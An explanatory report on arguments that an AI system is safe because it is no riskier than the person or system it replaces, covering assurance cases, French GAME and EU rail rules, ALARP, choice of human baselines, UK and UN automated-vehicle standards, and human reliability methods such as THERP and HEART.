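# Arguing that an AI system is no riskier than the person or system it replaces

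## The argument and the terms it uses

In a replacement argument, someone claims that an AI system is safe enough to use because it is no riskier than the person, team or technology that did the job before. People have applied the argument to driverless cars, medical screening, aircraft systems, government purchasing and software work. Much of its appeal comes from consistency. If an employer already accepts mistakes from its staff, rejecting a machine that makes no more of them looks arbitrary.

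A hypothetical haulage firm employs planners to choose routes for its fuel lorries. About four in every thousand of their routes lead a lorry towards a bridge it cannot pass under or a road too weak to carry it. The firm wants an AI system to plan the routes instead. When the directors ask whether this is safe, the project manager replies that the AI system gets no more routes wrong than the planners do, and that nobody thought the planners too dangerous to employ. The manager may be right, but is assuming several things, and identifying them requires some terms from safety engineering.

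### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Many engineers call it a safety case. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, the top claim of every such case is that the system will do what its owners want, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a narrower British defence standard, which ties the claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment".

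*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separately defines the three parts of an assurance case. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts, such as test results. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For the haulage firm, the claim might be that the AI planner is acceptably safe for fuel lorries in one region, and the evidence might be its results on several thousand past orders. The argument would have to explain why results on past orders support a claim about future ones. Without that explanation, the firm has test results but no assurance case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes a safety case from a mere collection of relevant information and from a checklist of good practice.

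Habli and colleagues trace the use of assurance cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. In each industry the regulator set the goal and left operators to show how they met it. Habli and colleagues favour the method, but they also report that critics find little robust evidence that it works, and that the review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 highlighted how it can become a paperwork exercise. So putting a replacement argument in an assurance case makes a missing step easier to spot but does not make the argument stronger.

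It also matters who makes the claim. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of a fleet of mobile robots, where the manufacturer claims acceptable safety for the intended use and the company operating the fleet claims it for the actual use. This difference matters a lot for a replacement argument, because a manufacturer that sells route-planning software to forty haulage firms cannot know how well each firm's planners did, while the firm itself may be able to find out.

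### Failure, risk and the baseline

A failure is an output or action that falls short of what the job requires, such as a route that the lorry cannot safely drive. The failure rate is the number of failures per stated unit of use, such as a route planned, a mile driven or a patient screened. Four failures per thousand routes is a different rate from four per thousand miles, so an "error rate" without a unit cannot be used in any comparison.

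Risk is something else. Kapusta and colleagues take their definition from a US military safety standard, in which risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and a mishap is an event that results in harm. A bad route is not yet a mishap. If the driver sees the height sign and turns round, the firm loses twenty minutes. What matters for risk is the uncaught failure, the one that no check, person or device stops before it can do harm. Risk in the sense of expected harm then comes to:

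risk per use = failure rate × share of failures that go uncaught × average harm from an uncaught failure

Two planners with the same failure rate can carry very different risks if drivers notice the mistakes of only one. Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity also treats one burning tanker as equivalent to some large number of scraped roofs, and a reader might reasonably reject that equivalence. Kapusta and colleagues also count as harm any undesirable impact on property, the environment, society or the mission, so the result depends on how wide a range of impacts the assessor considers.

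The predecessor is whoever or whatever did the job before the AI system. The baseline is the measured or modelled performance of that predecessor. If the predecessor was a group of human planners, for example, the baseline is a figure for their performance, which may be out of date or wrong.

Operating conditions are the places, times, users and other circumstances of use that the claim covers. They need to be stated because a good record in one setting, such as civilian roads, is not enough to show that a system will perform as well in another. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all British defence projects that include AI, requires teams buying a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle for military use to work out how military conditions differ from those the designers had in mind, then test for any drop in performance.

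### Absolute and comparative claims

An absolute claim is that the risk is below a stated limit, and a comparative claim is that it is no higher than before. Lee and colleagues call the second a "marginal safety claim", for use when people can infer relative safety but can't quantify absolute safety.

Habli and colleagues give an example that combines an absolute requirement with a comparative one. A neural network on a satellite looks for wildfires in the satellite's images and sends alerts to the ground. The system can miss a fire, or it can send crews to a fire that does not exist and leave them unavailable for a real one. The designers set an absolute requirement for missed fires, that the service identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area. They set a comparative requirement for false alerts, that the service produce no more than the current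 one, which averages 52 a month.

An inspector could check the 95% figure without knowing anything about the service now in use, but the limit on false alerts is meaningful only because somebody counted that service's false alerts. The count alone does not show that 52 a month is tolerable. The limit relies on the fire services' existing tolerance of false alerts, and they may have tolerated some of those alerts only because no better service was available.

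One of the two main reasons developers turn to comparative claims is that often nobody has agreed on a limit on acceptable risk. *Safety in AI systems*, from KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, notes that AMLAS, a method for structuring safety arguments about machine learning, sets out generic procedures but does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. A developer who follows AMLAS still has to find a limit elsewhere, and the performance of the existing staff or equipment is an obvious source.

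The other reason is that some jobs have no known correct answers to check against. Two officials who score the same bid for a government contract may disagree, and there is no record of the true score. We therefore can't compute an error rate for the officials or for an AI system, but we can compare how often scores disagree under each arrangement. Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research body CSIRO Data61, offer an argument pattern for such cases. They add that the systems or workflows now in place often never went through rigorous validation. Requiring an absolute claim about the AI system therefore seems to hold it to a standard that the existing system never had to meet.

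Older fields also accept arguments by comparison. Railway engineers have a principle that a new system should be at least as good as the existing one. The corresponding idea for automated driving, called a positive risk balance, is that automated driving should cause less harm in total than human driving.

A comparative claim is easier to state than an absolute one, but proving it takes two measurements instead of one, and people tend to skimp on measuring the predecessor. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments and found that comparative claims often relied on a "no worse than" baseline without specifying whether anyone had assured the comparator, or without setting a numerical threshold.

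### The five premises

The full replacement argument has five premises. Each appears below with what goes wrong at the haulage firm if it is false.

1. The people making the argument know the predecessor's risk. If the firm never tracked its planners' bad routes and what came of them, "no worse than before" compares the AI system with a guess.

2. The people concerned accept that risk today. If the firm hid the bad routes from its insurer and from the towns along the way, matching the planners preserves a risk that nobody agreed to.

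3. The AI system does the same job in the same operating conditions. If the planners' record includes night closures and oversized loads while the AI system's test covers only ordinary daytime deliveries, equal failure rates conceal a worse planner.

4. The AI system's risk is no higher, within a stated margin and with stated confidence. If the firm tries fifty routes and finds no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be several times the planners' four in a thousand.

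5. The change removes no safeguard and creates no new harm elsewhere. If the planners used to ring drivers about flooded roads and nobody does so now, more lorries can come to grief even though the planned routes are as good as ever.

The conclusion is that the AI system is acceptable if the predecessor was.

The "if" matters because premise 2 is about the risks people in fact accept, and the five premises do not settle whether people ought to accept them. People accept some risks because they have never heard of them or have no alternative. Someone who thinks the haulage firm should have sacked its planners years ago can agree with every premise and still object to the AI system.

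Premise 4 contains a margin because no test can show that two risks are exactly equal. Before the test, the firm fixes the largest amount by which the AI system may be worse and still count as "no worse". This is the non-inferiority margin, usually written δ. The premise then becomes a statement that somebody can check:

risk of the AI system − risk of the predecessor ≤ δ, with a stated level of confidence

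A generous δ makes the premise easy to establish and correspondingly weak.

Premises 3 and 5 are the most likely to fail unnoticed, because they depend on what the predecessor actually did, which may differ from the job description. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how nurses give intravenous drugs in intensive care. The written procedure suggests that a nurse should always have a written prescription first. In an emergency, though, the patient may need the drug at once, and a busy doctor may tell the nurse to give it before the prescription is written. Suppose a hospital brings in an AI system that will not act until the prescription is in the electronic record. The system follows the written procedure more strictly than the nurses did, and it might well do better in a comparison of prescribing errors, but it removes the flexibility that got drugs to patients in time.

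Human oversight raises a similar problem. Habli and colleagues point out that, in partial automation, a person has so far been assumed to watch over the machine and has often been treated as a central safeguard. If an organisation then hands the whole task to an AI system, the person whose performance set the baseline may also have been the one catching the failures. Keeping someone in the post may not solve this, because staff who feel unable to disagree with the AI system are a weak check on it.

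The short form of the argument heard in conversation, "humans make mistakes too", is true but establishes none of the five premises. It gives no rate, so the predecessor's risk remains unknown. It also doesn't establish whether anyone accepts the resulting harm, whether the AI system does the same job, or which safeguards disappear along with the staff. It can't support premise 4, that the AI system is no worse than its predecessor, because it is equally true of planners who go wrong four times in a thousand and planners who go wrong four times in ten. The remark is a good reply to somebody who would reject an AI system for making any mistakes at all, but it isn't enough to justify approving the system.

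The comparison between an AI system and its predecessor tends to come up before there is a system to test. The UK Ministry of Defence has a toolkit for assessing the ethical risks of AI projects, which is not currently public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a training tool that the defence laboratory Dstl helped to create. Another page of the tool, *The UK's AI Principles*, reproduces the toolkit's five opening questions, describes them as a kind of triage, and advises teams to begin assessing risk as early as the discovery phase. The first question requires a team to describe any human decisions that the system will replace, support or inform, and to say whether it will enhance or replace existing capabilities. Later questions cover the benefits of AI over existing approaches, the conditions of use, and how the system might fail. One of the AI Knowledge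 Tree's *Case Studies* makes the predecessor clear in its first paragraph, where the proposed system recommends decisions to military commanders and frees up several staff officer posts.

In its directive, the UK Ministry of Defence also calls for a "balance of risk judgement" between AI and existing technologies, and recommends that teams record their reasons when the risk is major or worse. These prompts are sensible and yield some of what premises 3 and 5 require. But a team could answer all five triage questions without finding out how often the staff officers make mistakes.

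## When the predecessor's risk can serve as the standard

Even if the haulage firm finds out how often its planners make mistakes, it must still explain why that rate is good enough for a new system (premise 2) and why people's record applies to software that does the job differently (premise 3). Engineers who build French metros and trams have had legal rules for such comparisons since 2003, and a European regulation now covers railways more generally. Officials wrote these rules for trains and signalling, so some of them fit a human predecessor well and others hardly at all.

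### What "overall at least as good" permits

The French principle is GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon" ("overall at least as good"). *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) defines it as offering a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. French law uses a near-synonym, "globalement au moins équivalent" (GAME). A May 2003 decree required this of urban guided transport, according to an early guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport. The current decree, from 2017, covers the safety of passengers, operating staff and third parties.

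The word "globally" gives designers some freedom to make trade-offs. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) allows a structural shortfall if a gain elsewhere in the design makes up for it, or if an operating measure such as extra maintenance makes it acceptable. For example, a tram that brakes a little more slowly than the old one might pass because it detects obstacles sooner. Without this freedom, hardly any new design would qualify, since few are better on every hazard.

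However, an operator may not use gains on accidents to individuals, such as a pedestrian struck by a tram, to offset a shortfall on collective accidents, such as derailments and fires. STRMTG cites the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them. The operator also may not take credit for passengers who switch from cars to the new tram, even though those passengers may well be safer. The agency worries that this would make future systems less safe. If cars are much more dangerous than trams, a tram builder could lower its safety standards considerably and still show an overall gain in safety.

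Both limits also apply to the haulage firm. Its manager could not justify an extra tanker fire by pointing to fewer scraped roofs, or claim credit for customers who switch from a more dangerous haulier.

"At least equivalent" is also stricter than it sounds, because the 2017 decree requires designers to take account of changes in good engineering practice and of experience with comparable systems. An exact copy of a fifteen-year-old tram may therefore fall short. Similarly, an AI system that replaces human planners would have to be compared with how a well-run planning office works today, which may differ from how this office has always worked.

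Despite its name, the French principle allows comparison with an existing system only when no suitable standard exists. Safety regulations come first where they apply, then recognised standards and technical guides. The remaining option, after comparison, is a full risk analysis. STRMTG names the first part of the European rail standard EN 50126 as a recognised method for that analysis. The second part, *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), covers risk assessment and the demonstration and acceptance of safety. EN 50126 is therefore one way to show that a system meets the goal, set by French law, of being no worse overall.

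### The European conditions for a reference system

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), amended in 2015, sets out a common method for judging the risk of changes to railways. It covers technical, operational and organisational changes, and applies in full when a change is significant. The company proposing the change decides whether it is significant by considering the worst credible consequence of failure, how novel and complex the change is, and whether the company could monitor and reverse it. The company must also count recent changes that it judged too small to matter. Under that last criterion, an employer who handed a job over to software one task at a time would have to count the earlier steps, even if it had judged each one minor.

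A company can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: by following a recognised code of practice, by comparison with a similar system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. It may combine them, and the independent assessor may not dictate the choice. Comparison requires a reference system, an existing system whose accepted safety level serves as the standard for a new one. The reference system must meet at least four conditions:

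- use has already proven its safety level acceptable, and it "would therefore still qualify for approval" in the country concerned;
- it has similar functions and interfaces to the new system;
- people use it under similar operational conditions;
- people use it under similar environmental conditions.

If the reference system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable for the new system too. The company can then take its safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or accident records, and must enter them in a register of hazards.

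Where the new system deviates from the reference system, the company has to show that the new system is still at least as safe, using a different reference system, a code of practice or an explicit risk estimate. If the company can't do this, it must find additional safety measures for the deviations.

Under this method, a comparison covers only particular hazards. For the haulage firm, the planners' record might cover the hazard of low bridges, but it could not cover a corrupted map update that spoils every route in one night, because nothing like that could happen to human planners. The firm would need separate evidence for that hazard, however well the AI system performed on average.

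### Can a person meet the conditions?

The most sensible reading of the European Commission's railway regulation seems to be that a signal box, with its staff, equipment and rulebook, can be a reference system but a lone signaller can't. The Commission excludes human operators and their actions from its definition of a "technical system". But a reference system only has to be a "system", a word the regulation also applies to operational and organisational parts of the railway, and the description of a system must include any relevant human elements.

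Experienced staff can meet the "proven in use" condition if somebody kept records of their work. For example, ten years of incident reports from a railway's signal boxes are evidence about signallers as a group, but route planning that nobody recorded would prove little, even over the same period.

Whether a firm can check that its staff would still qualify for approval depends on the occupation. A licensed train driver can resit the tests, which gives a clear answer. No authority ever approved the route planners, so they have no approval to requalify for. The firm could instead ask a safety manager whether, if they were designing the job today, they would let one person plan two hundred routes in a shift with nobody checking them. If the answer is no, the planners' record is a poor standard even if there have been few accidents.

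Similar functions are easy to find, since a planner and the software both turn an order into a route. Similar interfaces are much harder to find. A planner can phone the driver, notice that she hesitates, and ask a colleague who used the road yesterday, while the AI system gets only an order form and a map. Nearly every replacement of a person by software will fail the requirement for similar interfaces.

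The firm can keep operational conditions similar by limiting the AI system to the same region, lorries and kinds of order, but it then has to stick to those limits. Once planning a route costs almost nothing, the firm may start accepting last-minute orders that its planners would have turned down, and the planners' record would then no longer apply.

The regulation's examples of a system's environment include heat, shocks, vibration and electromagnetic interference. These hardly matter for office work, but they might matter in a driver's cab, because a person and a camera respond differently to heat and vibration.

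A well-documented, licensed workforce can therefore meet most of the conditions but will usually fail the one on interfaces. The replacement argument can still hold if the firm treats each lost interface as a deviation and shows by other means that safety has not dropped. For instance, the firm could give drivers a way to report flooded roads and test whether the AI system acts on the reports.

French regulators are more restrictive about automated vehicles. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), which covers automated road transport on predefined routes or in predefined areas, requires the reference system to be of the same type as the new one and to have run for at least two years with good results. An automated shuttle therefore needs another automated shuttle as its reference, not a bus with a driver, though the builder may be able to use evidence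 from other kinds of transport for shared components. Even with a suitable reference, the operator must analyse each route separately, because traffic, speeds and road users differ between routes.

In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then at the car-parts maker Bosch, observes that GAMAB could support a comparison with average human drivers, but that one could equally well call automated driving a fundamentally new technology rather than a replacement for the driver. On the second view there is no relevant predecessor, so the replacement argument can't be made. That goes too far for a system that takes over an existing bus route, since passengers and pedestrians face the same kinds of collision whether or not a person is driving. The view is more persuasive for hazards that only the automated version has.

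The French method does use data on human drivers in the full risk analysis. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) gives accident rates for conventional traffic in France from 2015 to 2019. On motorways there were about 1.9 fatal accidents per billion kilometres. Designers multiply this rate by 0.2 to reflect a competent and careful driver and the European Union's aim of reducing road deaths. This gives a target of about 0.38, five times stricter than the human record. STRMTG adds that meeting an average target does not excuse danger at a particular spot. If a shuttle handles one junction badly, the operator may have to alter the junction.

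### Cheap improvements and fixed limits

Even with a perfect reference system, one objection remains, which is that the new system may be as safe as the old one but still more dangerous than it needs to be.

Engineers address this with the ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes a version for railways in which assessors plot each risk on a grid of probability against severity. Risks in the green area are acceptable, those in the red area are unacceptable, and those in the yellow area require the company to consider any further measures that are reasonably possible. The cost of a measure should usually not outweigh its safety benefit. Under Burton's stricter account for the University of York, the company must show that the cost of reducing the risk further would be disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs slightly more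 than it saves may still be compulsory.

A hypothetical railway shows how a system can pass GAMAB and fail ALARP. Attendants at its 100 level crossings watch for vehicles stuck on the track and stop the trains. Vehicles get stuck 3,000 times a year, and the attendants miss 6. One missed vehicle in ten ends in a collision, and each collision kills one person on average. The railway values each death at £2 million in its cost comparisons. The expected harm is 0.6 collisions, or £1.2 million, a year.

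An AI camera system would miss 5 stuck vehicles a year, leading to 0.5 collisions and £1 million of harm. It does the same job at the same crossings and, assuming it creates no new hazard, it passes GAMAB.

Now suppose that 3 of the 5 misses happen when low sun dazzles the camera, and that a second camera facing the other way would prevent all 3. It would cost £400 per crossing per year, or £40,000 in total, and avoid 0.3 collisions, worth £600,000. Because the benefit is fifteen times the cost, the system fails the ALARP test without the second camera.

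With it, the remaining harm is £400,000 a year. Radar at every crossing would cost £3 million a year and could save at most that £400,000, so the railway can reasonably decline it under ALARP, which doesn't require a company to remove every risk.

Someone who favours the simple comparison might object that this is a double standard, since the attendants' huts may also have lacked some cheap improvement and nobody shut the crossings. But in principle ALARP applied to the attendants too, and having neglected that duty earlier doesn't entitle the railway to go on neglecting it. Replacement is also a good time to insist on improvements, because fitting a second camera during installation is likely to cost less than sending engineers back to 100 crossings later. The objector can fairly say that delay does harm, since each year spent arguing over improvements while the attendants carry on adds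 £200,000 of expected harm compared with the basic camera system.

The two tests are more alike in practice than their names suggest. If good engineering practice already includes a second camera, a French designer would also have to take account of that under GAME. The tests differ when an improvement is cheap and effective but is not yet standard practice. This will often happen with AI systems because engineering practice for them is so new.

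One weakness of ALARP, as van Veen points out, is that the people who use a risk grid choose the values along its edges. A company can therefore make a risk look tolerable by where it draws the lines. This helps explain the appeal of comparing a system with its predecessor, whose accident record is harder to adjust.

Minimum endogenous mortality is the principle that a technical system must not add significantly to the risks that people already face. It uses a minimum existing death rate, rather than the grid or the predecessor, to set a fixed limit on the risk to an individual. Suppose the limit for the level crossings is one death per 100,000 users a year. If 200,000 people use them regularly, the basic camera system's 0.5 deaths a year amount to one per 400,000 users, so it passes. If only 20,000 people use them, the figure is one per 40,000 and the system fails, although it is safer than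 the attendants. A fixed limit can therefore reject an improvement. It can also accept a system that is riskier than its predecessor, if the predecessor was far below the limit and the new system is only just below it.

European rail rules contain another kind of fixed limit. The trade journal Global Railway Review describes "harmonised design targets", which cap the rate of purely technical failures that could have critical or catastrophic consequences. For functional failures with potentially catastrophic consequences, STRMTG cites an indicative figure from EN 50126 of one failure per billion operating hours. No signaller could demonstrate that rate, and none is required to, because the regulation's definition of a technical system excludes people. When software takes over a task, it may therefore have to meet a numerical limit that never applied to the person who used to do it. A reason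 for this difference is that a design fault can repeat in every copy of a system until somebody finds it, though to supporters of the replacement argument the difference will look like prejudice against machines.

### A predecessor that was never assessed, or is unacceptable

Many employers don't know whether their current arrangement is acceptable. Under the European method, an unassessed predecessor can't serve as a reference system because nobody has proven it safe. A long period without reported accidents doesn't prove it safe either, since accidents may have gone unreported. This problem often arises with AI systems. Lee and colleagues found that developers of these systems tend to leave the baseline undefined.

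The employer can assess the predecessor's risk now, from incident records or by watching the work for a while, and then ask whether a new proposal with the same risk would be approved. If that is impractical, the employer can drop the comparison and estimate the AI system's risk directly.

In France, STRMTG states that showing a new system is equivalent to one with unsatisfactory safety cannot justify putting the new one into service. The European regulation has much the same effect because it requires that a reference system would still be approvable. This requirement also prevents a gradual decline in safety, in which each system is slightly worse than the one it replaces but every step looks harmless. This is a familiar problem with chains of comparisons between medical devices.

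Refusing the replacement, however, leaves the bad predecessor in place. If the attendants miss six vehicles a year and the cameras would miss five, rejecting the cameras because the attendants were never good enough means that people die who need not have. The problem is more extreme in the nuclear industry. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists possible uses of AI, including robots that would clean up decommissioned sites or enter areas where people would be at high risk. If the robots have to meet a standard that no existing arrangement meets, workers will keep entering those areas in the meantime.

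The reply is right about the choice between those two options, but it relies on three assumptions that are often false. The first is that the predecessor will stay in place if the AI system is refused, but the regulator might order the railway to improve or close the crossings. The second is that there is no better option, such as using the cameras and keeping an attendant at the busiest crossings. The third is that the AI system is safer, which can be difficult to establish. Adelard report that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach decisions by an opaque process, which makes hazard analysis very difficult. The people deciding may therefore know more about the predecessor's faults than about the AI system's.

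The reply also supports a different conclusion from the one the railway set out to prove. "Not acceptable by normal standards, but better than what we have" is an argument about the balance of risk and benefit. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, treats such arguments as a separate topic and covers how to tell when one is necessary. The guidance also calls for an assurance case to state and justify its criteria for acceptability and to disclose any known deficiencies. A railway that relied on the reply would have to write down that its cameras fall short of normal standards, by how much, and why it wants to use them anyway.

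Adelard list risk trade-off among the measures for addressing AI failures, alongside supervision and staff competence. They also recommend looking at the whole system around the AI before analysing the AI component. For a trade-off, that means comparing the whole system before and after the replacement. The cameras might spot stuck vehicles better than the attendants did and still leave the crossing less safe overall, because the attendants also helped people with pushchairs across and kept children off the line.

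If the three assumptions hold, refusing the AI system on principle is hard to defend. The natural outcome is a limited approval. The railway installs the cameras with the cheap improvements included, sets a date for reaching the normal standard, and agrees on the conditions under which it would stop using them. This approval is useful only while the railway can still go back to using attendants. Once it has dismissed them and demolished their huts, it will find it hard to withdraw the cameras, whatever date it agreed to. Under the European regulation, the inability to reverse a change is one of the reasons for treating it as significant.

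## Which human performance to compare with

The haulage firm's planners differ in skill, and each does better at nine in the morning than at the end of a double shift. Premise 1 requires the firm to know the predecessor's risk, so the firm first has to decide which planners' performance to use, and under what conditions.

### Four kinds of human baseline

An average baseline is the average performance of everyone now doing the job, including on their bad days. A competent-person baseline leaves out people who are tired, distracted, drunk or ignoring the rules. An expert baseline is the performance of the best person available. A team baseline is the performance of the whole system of work, including the tools people use and the colleagues who check the work.

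Suppose the firm's new AI system gets 2 routes wrong in every thousand. The planners average 4. Rested planners, who produce three quarters of the routes, get 2.5 wrong, and planners near the end of long shifts, who produce the rest, get 8.5 wrong. The best planner gets 1 wrong. These planners all work alone. In one office, a second planner checks each route against a map of bridge heights and catches four mistakes in five, so 0.8 bad routes in a thousand reach a driver.

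| Human baseline | Bad routes per 1,000 | Bad routes from the AI system (2 per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Average planner | 4 | Half as many |
| Competent, rested planner | 2.5 | A fifth fewer |
| Best planner | 1 | Twice as many |
| Planner with a checker | 0.8 | Two and a half times as many |

The AI system passes against the first two baselines and fails against the others, though nothing about it has changed.

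The case for comparing the AI system with average performance is that tired planners do plan routes. If the system got 3 routes in a thousand wrong, a firm that rejected it because rested planners get only 2.5 wrong would go on sending out 4 wrong routes in a thousand. The case for comparing it with a competent person is that the firm could also have shortened the shifts, and it seems odd to let an employer justify software by how badly it has overworked its staff. Premise 2 matters here too, because people may accept the mistakes of a planner who is paying attention without accepting those of one who has fallen asleep at work.

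The expert baseline is hard to defend as a minimum, because the best planner can't plan every route. That baseline makes more sense if she already handles all the awkward loads and the AI system would take those over.

In the office with a checker, the AI system would replace the team. Replacing both planners with the software would more than double the bad routes there, even though the same software halves them elsewhere. If the checker stayed and caught the software's mistakes as reliably as a colleague's, the figure would fall to 0.4. That assumption is doubtful, since software may make kinds of mistakes the checker has never learned to look for.

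### "Careful and competent" in British and UN rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorised self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out these aims in a consultation on a draft statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write this statement, which ministers must consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The department published the draft on 17 June 2026. The consultation ran until 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

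The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft sets it at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport argues that this is already more demanding than the average, which includes impaired, distracted and intoxicated drivers. According to the department's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. That makes it a better candidate for the accepted standard than an average that includes drunk drivers.

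Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland also considered requiring vehicles to be safer than the average human driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Everyone they consulted agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. One objection, reported by the Scottish Law Commission, was that all three standards were too low. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. The Department for Transport decided against a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one that could be measured, and partly because extra requirements might delay vehicles that would save lives.

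"Careful and competent" has no agreed numerical meaning either. The draft turns it into ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as them. This is the weakest step, because serious crashes are rare and two drivers who look equally careful for a week can have quite different crash rates over a lifetime. Ministers must therefore also assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

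The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It concluded that early British deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle met such a target, and that collision figures would come too late to help decide whether to authorise the vehicle.

If a developer uses human data, the tenth principle requires it to come from comparable places and circumstances and to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. An analyst can exclude crashes involving drunk drivers, but calculating a crash rate for sober drivers also requires excluding the miles that drunk drivers covered without crashing, which nobody records. Developers can instead model an attentive driver, as the American robotaxi company Waymo has done.

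The United Nations uses almost the same words. Its draft regulation on automated driving systems, which the Department for Transport quotes, requires "as a general concept" that such a system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A UN vehicle standards forum approved the rules in June 2026. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation on vehicle approval. That regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. As of October 2026 it is therefore still a draft, and it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

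Treating the competent and careful driver "as a general concept" gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it interprets the concept. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and the guidance would not favour any approach. The same words can therefore produce different baselines. For example, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering an assessment of automated lane-keeping in which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, which is close to an expert baseline.

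The European Transport Safety Council, commenting on a draft, called for a stricter rule that would make manufacturers use recent accident data for the particular area and service, and set a safety target above current performance. It gave the example of automated valet parking, where using decades-old national figures for whole vehicle categories could let safety get worse.

### Where human error rates come from

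Once the firm has chosen a baseline, it needs a number.

Incident reports are the easiest source to obtain, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported. If a planner rings a driver ten minutes later to correct a route, nobody files a report. This makes the human error rate look too low, which is unfair to an AI system if the firm logs all its mistakes automatically. Crash statistics have the same gap because many minor crashes go unreported. The Department for Transport also warns that data-collection problems in some police forces affect local comparisons more than national trends.

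Watching people work catches mistakes that nobody would report. However, at a rate of 4 bad routes in a thousand, an observer has to check 250 routes on average to find one, and planners who know that someone is checking will probably take more care than usual.

A simulator can put fifty planners through the same flood, which the firm might otherwise see once in ten years. But the planners know that something is about to go wrong and that nobody will be hurt if they make a mistake. They may be more alert than on an ordinary working day. They may also do worse than usual if the simulator leaves out a colleague they would normally ask.

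When there is too little data of any kind, engineers estimate error rates with human reliability methods. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out one of the best known, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst divides a task into steps, takes an error probability for each step from tables, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. THERP also allows for the fact that a second person's mistakes may depend on the first person's. If a checker working independently would miss a mistake with probability *p*, the probability of missing one that a colleague has just made is:

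- *p* with no dependence
- (1 + 6*p*) / 7 with moderate dependence
- (1 + *p*) / 2 with high dependence

Suppose *p* is 0.05 and the planner being checked makes 4 mistakes in a thousand routes. The checker then misses 0.2 bad routes per thousand with no dependence, about 0.74 with moderate dependence, and 2.1 with high dependence. The firm observed 0.8, which is close to the moderate figure. An AI system that gets 2 routes in a thousand wrong has ten times the team's error rate if there is no dependence, but a slightly lower rate than the team if dependence is high. An analyst who has never watched the two planners work could choose any of the three assumptions.

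HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. Jeremy Williams developed it in Britain in the 1980s. The analyst picks one of a few generic task types, each with a basic error probability, and multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error probability = basic probability × [(maximum effect − 1) × proportion that applies + 1] × …

Routine, rapid, well-practised work has a basic error probability of 0.02. Shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If an analyst judges that a tenth of that effect applies to the planners, the multiplier is 2 and the estimate is 40 bad routes in a thousand. A colleague who puts the proportion at a half gets a multiplier of 6 and an estimate of 120. The firm's records show 4 in a thousand. The records may miss many mistakes, or the generic task may describe route planning poorly.

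Engineers designed these methods to find weak points in plants, where overestimating human error is prudent because it leads to more protection. In a replacement argument, overestimating human error reduces protection because it makes a riskier AI system look acceptable. If the firm used 40 errors in a thousand as its baseline, an AI system that got 30 wrong would look like an improvement, even though it sent out more than seven times as many bad routes as the records show for the planners.

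An accurate rate of human performance can still be the wrong one to compare an AI system with. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) criticises using clinicians' historic performance, taken out of context, as a primary benchmark for clinical AI, because it may not be appropriate in new or unforeseen situations. The human baseline can also change after the AI system is introduced, for example if clinicians lose skills they no longer practise.

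### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some human decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes human and AI performance hard to compare, because the two may disagree about the cases whose outcomes were never observed.

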